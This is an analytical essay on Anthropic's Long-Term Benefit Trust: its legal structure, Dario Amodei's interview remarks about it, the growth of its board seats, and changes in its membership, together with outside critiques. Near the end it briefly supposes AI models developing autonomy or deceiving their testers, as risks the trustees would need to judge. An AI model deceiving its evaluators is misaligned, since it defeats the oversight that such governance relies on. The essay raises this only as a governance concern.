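# Dario Amodei's public explanations of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

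## What the Trust is and where Amodei explained it

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust, or LTBT) is a body of up to five people who elect and remove some of the directors of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. The trustees own no equity in Anthropic and do not run it. Anthropic designed their power over board seats to grow until it covered a majority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, spoke about the arrangement in interviews in 2023 and 2024, usually for about a minute at a time. Most of the detail comes from the company's blog, its general counsel and its outside lawyers. These accounts, like Amodei's, come from people who worked for Anthropic or had advised it, so none of them is neutral.

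### Boards and public benefit corporations

A company's board of directors chooses, supervises and can replace the chief executive. In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors, can remove them, and can sue them for breaching their fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act in the interests of the company and its stockholders. When Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, it added that companies often pay directors in stock, which ties their wealth to the share price. Lawyers have long argued about whether directors may look after anyone besides stockholders. Anthropic took no side, saying only that these powers and incentives all push directors towards stockholders' financial interests.

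Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a legal form available in Delaware. A PBC's directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for the long-term benefit of humanity.

In practice, being a public benefit corporation (PBC) does less than the name suggests. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that the form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue directors who neglected the mission. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, discussed the form in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a podcast episode from before the Trust was public. She said that if Anthropic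 held back a language model it judged unsafe, a PBC would have a good legal defence against stockholders who complained about the lost revenue, unlike an ordinary company. She also thought the structure ensured that public benefit would win any conflict with profit, which overstates its effect, though she warned that she was not a lawyer. Dario Amodei put less weight on the law in the same episode. He described the PBC mainly as a way to signal the company's intentions, so that investors, employees and outsiders would know what to expect.

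A PBC widens what directors may consider but doesn't change who elects them. Directors who delay a product for safety have some protection in court, but the stockholders can still vote them out. If a board never delays anything, members of the public can't hold it accountable. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that the PBC form gave its directors legal latitude without making them answerable to anyone other than stockholders. The company wanted a counterweight to commercial pressure, so it needed someone other than stockholders to elect directors.

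### The design announced in September 2023

Anthropic's solution was to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. It amended its charter to add the stock at the close of its Series C, a round of venture funding. Unlike ordinary shares, which usually combine a vote with a claim on the company's profits, Class T stock mainly gives the Trust the power to elect and remove a set number of directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an October 2023 post by John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, describes the stock's financial claim as "very small". Morley is a law professor at Yale, Berger and Simmerman are partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and all three served as Anthropic's outside counsel in designing the Trust. Their post is the fullest account of the design from that period.

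The number of directors the Trust could appoint was to rise from one of five to three, on a schedule of dates and fundraising milestones. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, cites an April 2026 announcement by Anthropic that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority. Other stockholders elect the remaining directors, and Anthropic created one seat for its Series C and later investors.

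Class T stock also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Anthropic calls these terms "protective provisions", a phrase that in venture finance usually refers to a power to block something. Going by what Anthropic and its lawyers wrote, the Trust's provisions only require notice, and neither post listed the actions that trigger it. Trustees who objected to an action could argue with the directors or, once they had enough seats, replace them.

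The first five trustees were:

- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, as chair
- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, a development charity
- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and founder of the Alignment Research Center
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, a group that supports effective altruist causes

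Anthropic said its board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, while TIME reported that the company's executives chose them. Either way, Anthropic selected the first people who would hold this power over it. Each trustee serves a one-year term, which the lawyers present as a way to make trustees re-evaluate one another often. The sitting trustees elect new ones. In 2026, for instance, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Morley and colleagues explain that trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments and consider their views. Amodei is therefore consulted about new trustees, who help choose the board he answers to, but he has no vote on their appointment.

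The LTBT also has an unusual legal form. It is a "purpose trust", which Delaware law allows, and its trustees serve a goal and have no beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the trustees manage property for particular beneficiaries, such as the children of someone who has died, and the beneficiaries can go to court if the trustees misbehave. The LTBT's goal mirrors Anthropic's own. Trustees must use their powers to see that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects.

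Because the Trust has no beneficiaries, someone else must be able to hold the trustees to that goal. The trust agreement gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough share of the company for long enough. The lawyers call this accountability, and trustees whom nobody could challenge would also be a problem. But the public, which the Trust is meant to benefit, has no such right, while the stockholders, whose financial interests the trustees must balance against the public's, do. Zach Stein-Perlman singled out this provision in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post of May 2024. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

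Under a separate agreement, trustees can request whatever information or resources are reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer data or avoiding an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit. The lawyers do not explain who settles a dispute over a refusal, which I think would matter in a crisis.

Anthropic wrote that it expected the board to keep making the important decisions and did not expect the Trust to intervene in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy. The trustees can advise the board, but their influence comes mainly from appointing directors.

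### What Amodei said, in order of date

The public record starts with Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023), published on 17 July, in which Amodei does not discuss the Trust. He referred listeners to the article three weeks later. Its reporter, Dylan Matthews, had visited Anthropic's offices that May, and the company gave him an early look at the new structure. Matthews quoted Amodei on leaving OpenAI, the rival lab where Anthropic's founders had worked, and on competing with it over safety. He described the Trust in his own words and cited Israel, who told him that executives could not veto the trustees' choice of successors. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), given to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July, introduced Anthropic as a public benefit corporation but did not mention the Trust either.

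Amodei discussed the Trust twice, about forty minutes apart, on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, released on 8 August 2023. The first time, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, had been asking who should control superhuman AI. Amodei thought governments would have to be substantially involved, through some politically legitimate process that nobody could yet specify. Patel asked whether the Trust was meant to be that body. Amodei replied that it was "a much narrower thing", which made decisions for Anthropic. He mentioned the Vox article, promised to say more later in the year, and explained that the Trust would gain the power over time to appoint a majority of the board. He said its members were a mixture of experts in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), national security and philanthropy.

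That is accurate on the main point but imprecise on another. According to Anthropic, the Trust elects the people who make the decisions, which is a weaker power than making them. It would be unfair to make too much of a phrase from an unscripted conversation, especially since Amodei went on to describe the power of appointment correctly. Still, a listener could have thought that the trustees would decide whether to release a model.

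Patel then asked whether, if Anthropic built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across the board, and the Trust controlled Anthropic, the Trust would control AGI. Amodei disagreed, because in his view controlling a company did not entitle anyone to make decisions about AGI on humanity's behalf. If Anthropic did end up with a broad role, he would want to widen the Trust's membership to include people from around the world. Alternatively, the Trust could stay narrow and a broader committee could oversee every company's AGI. He presented both as possibilities and warned against being too "utopian" about a new problem. His answer did not cover what would happen if Anthropic built AGI first and no broader body existed.

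In the second passage, Patel asked how Anthropic had persuaded investors to put in hundreds of millions or billions of dollars when shareholder value was not its main concern. Amodei brought up the Trust himself. He said that every traditional investor had looked at it, and that some shrugged while others worried that a "body of random people" might steer the company against shareholders' interests. He added that there were legal limits on that, and that discussing it with each investor had helped everyone reach a shared understanding.

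He also told Patel that some version of the Trust had been in development since Anthropic began, "even formally". The company's later account supports this. Anthropic's 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was not due to elect its first director until 2023, and the company used that time to rework the legal structure. TIME later dated the decision to set up the Trust to 2023, which fits the finished version better than the original idea.

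Amodei's next statements followed a crisis at OpenAI, whose board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later under pressure from staff and investors. That weekend, Anthropic's own investors and clients asked Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. TIME's article of 30 May 2024, "How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes", started from this episode. Amodei told the magazine that watching the crisis had made him feel Anthropic's structure "was the right approach", because its checks and balances made a similar collapse "much harder". He also discussed harms that markets fail to price, and contrasted Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic with Microsoft's deal with OpenAI.

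Amodei does not name the Trust in any of these quotations. He speaks of the governance structure as a whole, which includes the PBC and the ordinary stockholder seats. The article's specifics came from other sources. Israel explained the directors' legal duties and who held voting shares. The timetable for the Trust's seats came from him and from incorporation documents that TIME reviewed, and the description of the Trust's duties came from Anthropic's blog post.

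TIME's cover story of the same month, *Inside Anthropic*, also by Billy Perrigo, described the PBC and the Trust together and reported Amodei's argument that the system aligned the interests of the public, employees and shareholders without making the company unstable. "We mostly run the business like normal," Amodei told him, adding that Anthropic could "do the right thing" when its actions affected people who had no part in the transaction. This claim also covers the whole structure, so it is hard to tell how much of this he attributed to the Trust. In June, TIME published a longer excerpt from his May interview as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on Being an Underdog* (2024). It covers funding, competitors, inequality and the coming presidential election, but not the Trust.

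## Why he said Anthropic needed a check on commercial pressure

Amodei told TIME in 2024 that the market handles many things very well, but that AI also has externalities, meaning good or bad effects on people who took no part in the transaction. The usual example is factory pollution, which harms people downwind. Amodei listed three such risks: AI models that develop autonomy, threats to national security, and economic disruption "in ways we haven't seen before". He wanted a company "equipped to handle that whole range of issues".

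Anthropic had filled in two steps missing from that short version when it announced the Trust in 2023. First, it explained why an ordinary company would handle these risks badly. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for terms that reflect how a deal affects them, but the general public has no contract with Anthropic and no way to charge it for a risk. The larger these externalities, the less Anthropic expected the usual rules of corporate governance to serve the public. Second, it explained why a company should deal with the problem itself, when governments normally tax or regulate such harms. Anthropic said AI was advancing too fast for laws and social norms to have caught up.

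If Amodei is right about the size of the risks, his remarks on externalities are a good reason not to let stockholders alone choose the directors. They are a weaker argument for the Trust in particular. TIME printed them in its passage about the public benefit corporation, as the founders' reason for experimenting with the company's structure in 2021, and they would support many other designs equally well. They also don't show whether five trustees, whom the public does not choose, would weigh the public's interests correctly.

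Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that a company gains a clear economic advantage from each extra week that it has the best model on the market, while its safety researchers grow more confident in a model the longer they test it. Israel called the two "at least theoretically in tension" and said it was very important that nobody "railroaded" Anthropic into launching a model it was not sure was safe. Two years later, Amodei was still warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make AI's risks more acute.

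In its announcement of the Trust, Anthropic said that profit and safety often support each other, because safety research depends on building frontier models and commercial success helps pay for them. It wanted the Trust for extreme events. For example, the trustees could ensure that the company's leaders had an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks rather than put being first to market above everything else. But if revenue pays for the safety research, a trustee who cared only about the mission could still favour an early launch.

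### What he told investors

The investors Amodei described to Patel in 2023 had reason to worry, since any restraint would cost them money. By his account, the talks moved from the Trust itself to the question of what Anthropic might do against the interests of a traditional investor. Amodei gave Patel no examples and did not mention whether anyone had declined to invest after hearing the answer.

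These conversations are useful because investors who dislike the arrangement can decline to invest, and those who go ahead cannot later claim that the Trust surprised them. A less comfortable possibility is that the company also learns how much restraint its investors will tolerate and plans accordingly. Amodei said that the talks had helped to get everyone "on the same page", which would be true whether or not the company does this.

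After Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026, the company could no longer talk to every investor, so people buying its shares had to rely on what it disclosed. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described executives courting these investors in October with fast-growing revenue and technology, while the rules governing the Trust remained undisclosed. Four days after the article appeared, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described the Trust on its cover page and included the trust agreement as an exhibit.

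When Patel asked Amodei why he kept such a low profile, Amodei said he disliked the trend of "personalizing companies". He wanted people to think about "the nameless, bureaucratic institution and its incentives" more than about him, because friendly faces can be misleading. He was not discussing the Trust, but the standard suits it well. Applying it means asking who can remove whom rather than whether Amodei means well. Anthropic has not kept to this standard entirely. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that, in the 2026 filing, the company described its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and gave them 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters.

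### The OpenAI comparison

OpenAI's board said it had fired Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors belonged to a nonprofit board and had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, so they were legally free to act. But Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, was among the investors who objected, and the staff who objected held valuable equity. When Altman returned, most of the directors who had fired him left the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to the firing.

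Amodei said Anthropic's "checks and balances" made a repeat of what happened at OpenAI much harder, but TIME does not quote him on which checks he meant. Israel's explanation was that directors chosen by the Trust still owe fiduciary duties to stockholders. TIME inferred that these directors probably could not act as drastically as OpenAI's had, and that they would face much the same incentives as the rest of the board. Some critics think Israel overstated the legal obstacle, because directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public interest against returns.

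The good judgement of directors the Trust had chosen also could not have protected Anthropic from a similar firing in November 2023, because the Trust had not yet elected anyone to the company's board. It announced its first director only in the week that TIME published Amodei's remarks.

Two things went wrong at OpenAI. The board removed a chief executive but could not win the support of staff and investors, and then people with money at stake defeated the board, which was supposed to resist them. Anthropic's investors and clients were calling Israel about the first problem. Amodei's argument about externalities implies that the public should care more about the second, which fiduciary duties to stockholders do little to solve. Anthropic's employees also hold shares, so a board that defied them could face similar pressure.

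One structure can, up to a point, both reassure investors and restrain the company, because much of what frightens investors is surprise. They can plan more easily for a policy of delaying models that fail their tests, or for a board whose members change through elections, than for a chief executive's removal over a weekend. The two aims conflict when restraint becomes very expensive. If investors could be certain that the Trust would never cost them much, it would be useless in the extreme cases for which Anthropic designed it.

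### A profitable model that needs more testing

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that customers want to buy, and its safety team asks for three more months. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) imagines a similar dispute in which the company has promised delivery and reserved computing capacity, and its finance chief foresees a shortfall in the quarter's results.

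Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Under it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than the trustees, make the first decision on whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and whether its release plan is acceptable. In this example, Amodei would therefore be one of the two people deciding whether to overrule the safety team.

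The trustees could learn about the dispute from the company's risk report on the model and use their general right to information to ask which tests remained unfinished. Since 29 April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers, under a revision described in Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). Such a review would give the trustees evidence from someone who didn't build the model and doesn't need to sell it.

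Whether the trustees could stop the launch depends on how Anthropic justifies it. Sharma explains that if the company argues mainly that its model adds relatively little risk, given the risks other companies' systems already pose, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. The trustees could therefore refuse, which is the clearest power over a release that they are known to have. But this power applies to only one kind of argument, and a company under pressure could choose a different one. It also comes from a company policy, which is easier to change than a charter. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July 2026.

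If the launch did not need their approval, the trustees would have to work through the board. They could start with its safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust had elected both. If persuasion failed, the outcome would depend on the board's vote.

According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post (loops, 2026), the board had seven seats shortly before the public offering. Dario and Daniela Amodei held two, a director elected by preferred stockholders held one, and the other four belonged to the Trust, which had left one vacant. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break a tie, so if the Trust's three directors had voted for more testing and the other three for release, he could have decided the matter.

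The trustees could have filled the vacant seat and turned that tie into a four-to-three majority for delay. If one of their directors had sided with management, they could have removed that person and elected someone else. The new majority could then have postponed the launch or, if Amodei resisted, replaced him. Sharma notes that Anthropic's proposed charter adds approval requirements for one of the Trust's four seats, so the trustees may not be free to choose all four directors.

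Replacing directors takes time because the trustees need to find a suitable candidate, consult the company and hold a vote. A launch can happen in a day, so replacing directors is better suited to changing the next decision than the current one. The prospect of removal could still affect the current decision, but only if directors believed the trustees would remove them for approving a reckless release.

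It is unclear who at Anthropic has the final say on whether a model is safe enough to release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for deferring to the board on such questions. OpenAI's rule is now clearer. Its chief executive also makes the initial decision, but a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general lets a safety committee of the nonprofit halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

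### What the Trust is known to have done

Apart from choosing directors, the Trust's best-documented work concerns the safety policy. When Anthropic adopted the policy in 2023, it said the board would consult the Trust before approving changes. The company later committed to giving trustees its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing the model. The 2026 versions added powers of review and approval, which expanded the trustees' authority, at least on paper, from being consulted to having a veto in one situation.

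Less is public about the trustees' dealings with management. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined the Trust in January 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the Trust's role as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders. Anthropic (2026) ended its first *Public Benefit Report* with a commentary from the trustees. In July, Anthropic (2026) described the Trust more strongly, as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

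Bilanz reported that the Trust can block important decisions, but as of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of it doing so or removing a director. The trustees may have talked management out of bad ideas in private, or they may never have objected to anything. In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not publicly demonstrating that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The Trust's veto over some risk reports partly answers that criticism, though nobody outside the company has seen the trustees use it against a profitable launch.

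Anthropic did accept a costly delay in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Whether the trustees played any part in this is unconfirmed. Amodei also wrote there that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The delay is good evidence that Amodei was willing, but it would support his claims for the Trust only if the trustees had required it or at least pressed for it.

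### Objections from outside the company

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who voted to fire Altman, doubt that any such arrangement can hold. In an article for The Economist that TIME quoted, they applauded companies' genuine efforts to govern themselves but argued that without external oversight, self-regulation ends up "unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives", and that governments must play an active role. They wrote from experience, having watched investors and employees undo the firing in less than a week.

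So far as Anthropic has replied, it agrees that governments need to regulate AI. It presented the Trust as a response to laws that had not caught up, Amodei has advocated regulation since 2023, and the November essay proposes principles for AI legislation. The remaining dispute is over how much the Trust is worth until such laws exist. If Toner and McCauley are right, it is likely to fail when the stakes are highest, which is when Anthropic says it should matter most.

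Daniel Colson, who runs a research group called the AI Policy Institute, told TIME he had a different objection. He thought Anthropic's overriding priority was keeping up with the leading AI companies, because it believes it must train frontier models to do good safety research on them. When it eventually needed more capital, its directors would ask whether they had to partner with a big technology company or "swallow any other kind of potential poison pill", and their duty to the company would push them to agree. This could happen without any trustee being corrupt or careless, since the alternative might be the company's collapse.

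Amodei accepted that Anthropic would probably have to raise more money. He told TIME that its deals with Amazon and Google were "worlds apart" from Microsoft's with OpenAI, under which Microsoft was to receive 49% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion investment. Amazon and Google each owned less than 15% of Anthropic, according to TIME's source. He also argued that if Anthropic could "do more with less", it would attract resources. This argument answers the worry that Anthropic might run out of money, but not Colson's main point, which was about what investors might ask for in return.

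So far, events have supported Amodei's position on control. Anthropic went public at an expected valuation of about $1.5 trillion without giving a technology company control of its board, and the Trust kept its right to elect a majority. But Anthropic is still under pressure to make money. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Her example was competition from Chinese models with fewer guardrails, which might tempt Anthropic to loosen its own.

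Colson thought Anthropic had done a good job on its structure, and a better one than OpenAI, but he also called such private arrangements "extremely illegitimate" as a way to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI). Amodei had conceded much of this to Patel a year earlier, when he said that controlling Anthropic would not entitle the Trust to make decisions about AGI for humanity.

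## The promised board majority and how it arrived

Amodei told Patel in August 2023 that the Trust "over time gains the ability to appoint the majority" of the board, but he gave no date. The following month, Anthropic said the Trust would elect a majority within four years, regardless of how quickly the company met its fundraising milestones. Counting from that announcement, the deadline is September 2027.

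The Trust can have the right to elect most of the directors without having used it, and it can lose a majority it has elected if some of those directors resign. Amodei's sentence was only about the right, while the company promised that the Trust would elect a majority.

### When the right arrived

Morley and colleagues gave no dates or fundraising targets for the rise from one seat to three. In May 2024, TIME published the dates, which it got from Israel and the incorporation documents. The Trust could elect one of five directors at that point, two from July 2024 and three from November 2024. Anthropic had already passed the fundraising milestones. If the documents took effect as written, the Trust had the right to elect a majority fourteen months after the announcement, nearly three years before the four-year deadline.

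Anthropic had given two reasons for phasing in the Trust's power. The first was that the structure was an experiment and the company wanted time to correct its course. The second was a hypothesis that young companies work best with few stakeholders, and that checks matter more as a company matures and affects more people. Fundraising milestones suit the second reason well, since a company that raises billions is usually becoming more consequential. They suit the first badly because Anthropic raised money so quickly that the Trust became entitled to a board majority about six months after electing its first director, which left little time to learn from the experiment.

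### The directors the Trust elected

That first director was Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent. Anthropic announced his election on 29 May 2024. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, left the board at the same time, so it stayed at four members with a fifth seat empty. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, came next. In a statement Anthropic published in January 2026, Neil Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair, confirmed that the Trust had appointed both men.

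In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan and that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board". The announcement listed all seven directors but did not identify the Trust's four appointees. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan are three of them. The fourth must be either Chris Liddell, who had joined in February, or Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not say who appointed him.

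Kingston at first took the April statement to mean that the Trust had chosen Liddell. Zach Stein-Perlman then suggested that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei toward the majority, and Kingston came to think this more likely. Another commenter under *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* believed that Amodei's seat had passed from common stockholders to the Trust in November 2024 and that the trustees had never replaced her, but could not recall a clear source. The date matches TIME's timetable.

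Anthropic can't have been counting both Liddell and Daniela Amodei, because the Trust would then already have had four of the six directors before Narasimhan arrived, and his appointment would not have created the majority. The best evidence for Liddell is the company's charter. In the version that Anthropic amended in September 2026, as loops read it, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi hold the three seats that stockholders fill, so Liddell must hold one of the Trust's four. Both accounts could be true if Daniela Amodei held a Trust seat on the old board of five and moved to a stockholder seat when the board grew. But it would be a stretch to call her "Trust-appointed" because the trustees had left her in place, so Liddell is the more natural reading of the April count too.

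The choice between them matters because a majority that depended on Anthropic's president, who is also the chief executive's sister, would have been a weak check on him. The table counts Liddell as the Trust's choice.

| Date | Event | Seats the Trust could fill | Its directors among those sitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces the Trust | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| 29 May 2024 | Anthropic announces Kreps; Muehlhauser leaves | 1 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
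| July 2024 | Second seat falls due | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| November 2024 | Third seat falls due | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| May 2025 | Hastings joins | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 13 February 2026 | Liddell joins | Not public | 3 of 6 |
| 14 April 2026 | Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 22 May 2026 | Kreps leaves | 4 of 7 | 3 of 6 |

For the six months after November 2024, the Trust was entitled to choose most of the board but had chosen only one of its members. It later held a majority of the sitting directors for thirty-eight days.

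Kreps announced his departure on LinkedIn, and loops presumed that he had a conflict of interest. His seat was still vacant on 7 October 2026, and there is no known announcement of a successor since. In the registration statement it filed later that month, Anthropic said the Trust's directors would make up a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. That phrase includes empty seats, so the claim is accurate whether or not the trustees ever replace Kreps. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* that the company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. If the seat was still empty that day, the Trust controlled most of the board's seats but had chosen only half of its sitting directors.

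### What an empty seat costs

The vacancy turns a possible four-to-three win for the Trust's directors into a tie that Amodei can break. Under the charter that loops read, he can break it only while he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. He would therefore in effect have two votes on most questions, and management would prevail if the two groups voted against each other while the seat was vacant.

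The exception for conflicts would probably apply if the directors voted on dismissing Amodei. He could not then break a tie, but a tied motion normally fails, so he would keep his job. If he could not vote at all, the Trust's three directors could dismiss him by three votes to two.

This arithmetic assumes that directors vote with whoever elected them, and there is no public evidence that they do. A director elected by stockholders might well side with the Trust's directors on a safety question. loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the public offering, so the tie-break may also have changed.

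The trustees could have solved the problem by electing someone, and loops wanted them to "really get on" with it. It's hard to disagree, although a company preparing to go public needs directors who can withstand close scrutiny, and finding one takes time. The charter also implied that the Trust had signed a voting agreement with other stockholders, which might have restricted how it chose directors. That agreement was not public when loops wrote.

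### Early, late and undated

Amodei's statement about the Trust's "ability" to appoint a board majority was true by November 2024 if the schedule ran as TIME reported. In April 2026, about seventeen months before the deadline, Anthropic fulfilled its commitment that the Trust would actually elect a majority.

The Trust appears to have elected its first director late. Its predecessor was due to elect one in 2023, but the Trust elected nobody until May 2024. Anthropic has not said whether the 2023 date still applied after it redesigned the structure. The announcement of Kreps's election came soon after the critical post on the Trust's powers. One commenter there was about 75% confident that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was trying to save face. Another thought coincidence or questions from inside the company more likely, though neither commenter had seen the milestones.

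Anthropic never promised that the trustees would fill a new seat within a certain time, or that they would replace a director who left, so Kreps's empty seat breaks no commitment. This is a weakness in the commitment, which covered only reaching a majority. A majority can check commercial pressure only if it is in place when the board makes a decision.

Anthropic's own wording has made the timeline harder to follow. Kingston found it strange that, months after the April announcement, the company still linked to a description of the Trust that said its majority was yet to come. As late as October, Kahn wrote in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) that the Trust would "eventually" elect a majority.

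### The people who choose the directors

Amodei's description of the trustees as experts in AI alignment, national security and philanthropy was fair in August 2023. Paul Christiano was an expert in alignment, Jason Matheny in national security, and Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson in philanthropy.

Amodei's list of the trustees' fields stopped being accurate within nine months. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic said the trustees would elect replacements "in due course". By the time it announced Kreps, the three remaining trustees all came from philanthropy, and no trustee represented the other two fields on the list.

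The first new trustee was Richard Fontaine, head of the think tank Center for a New American Security, who joined in June 2025. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026 as Bahl and Robinson left. Ben Bernanke joined in July, and Cuéllar left in August. In October the trustees appointed Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Only Shah remains from the original five, which shows that the one-year terms are renewable.

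The Trust has been at least one member short for nearly all of the time since December 2023. In 2026, when its only members were Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke, Kingston wondered whether investors had voted to shrink it. Kahn's report suggests that the seats were just vacant. The Trust had two open seats, and one was still open after Stubbs filled the other.

Critics have worried since at least 2024 that the Trust lacks alignment expertise. That year, Stein-Perlman called it "maybe quite concerning" if the two AI safety experts had left without similar replacements while the Trust was also appointing people from outside AI safety to the board. He also wished that someone focused on safety had replaced Muehlhauser. Two years later, Kingston thought that foreign policy and economic disruption might be well represented among the trustees, but that alignment and loss of control of AI seemed less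 so. Kingston noted, however, that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Mowshowitz (2026) read the registration statement and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

There is a reasonable case for the broader membership. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, and a good alignment researcher may not be especially good at judging who will stand up to a chief executive. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, Shah pointed to his "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" during the 2008 financial crisis, qualities close to what one would want from a trustee in an emergency. Anthropic also argued that AI may have larger economic effects than any other modern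 technology, and it cited the growing overlap between AI capabilities and geopolitical risk when it announced Fontaine's appointment. A similar argument applies to the directors. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, in an industry where companies must show that a product is safe before they sell it.

These appointments also match two of the three risks Amodei listed for TIME in 2024. Fontaine knows national security and Bernanke knows economic disruption. The first risk on the list was that AI models might develop autonomy, and no current trustee has made a career of studying it. Stubbs comes closest. He advises the US government on defence and technology as a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists, and has written about how to keep research reproducible when AI models answer the same question differently. He can presumably tell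 a good experiment from a bad one, but working out whether a model is deceiving its testers is a specialised problem.

The gap matters more in 2026 than it did in 2023 because the trustees' work has become more technical. Even with help from outside reviewers, trustees who must approve a risk report have to decide what to ask and whether to believe the answer. Anthropic has kept its stated aim for trustees' expertise. The registration statement lists the same four fields as the 2023 announcement, in the same order, with AI safety first. But the company has never set a date for replacing Christiano with another alignment specialist.

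Cuéllar's departure raises a different concern, about independence. After about seven months as a trustee, he left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. During those months the Trust appointed Narasimhan and, on the likelier reading, Liddell. Trustees receive pay only for their time and service, so that they gain nothing by pleasing the company. But a trustee who hoped for a senior job there afterwards would have a reason to avoid quarrels with management. Nothing public suggests that this influenced Cuéllar, and he gave up his seat when he took the post. Still, Matheny had resigned over only potential conflicts, a stricter standard than letting trustees go straight to work for the company they were supposed to check.

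## The limits he acknowledged and who can overrule the Trust

In 2023, Amodei said that the people building powerful AI, democratically elected authorities, and the individuals it will affect should all have a part in managing it. Shortly afterward, he told Patel that the Trust was "a much narrower thing" than a body to govern advanced AI.

The Trust falls well short of that, and Amodei never claimed otherwise. He told Patel that people should experiment with governance while the technology was less powerful, so that they would have an answer in time. The Trust could count as one of those experiments, though he didn't call it one. Anthropic's models have become far more capable since then, but the Trust still has at most five seats, and nobody outside it votes on who fills them.

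Amodei also mentioned "legal limits" on acting against shareholders' interests but did not name any. He then described discussing costly decisions with investors, so he can't have meant that the law forbids all such decisions.

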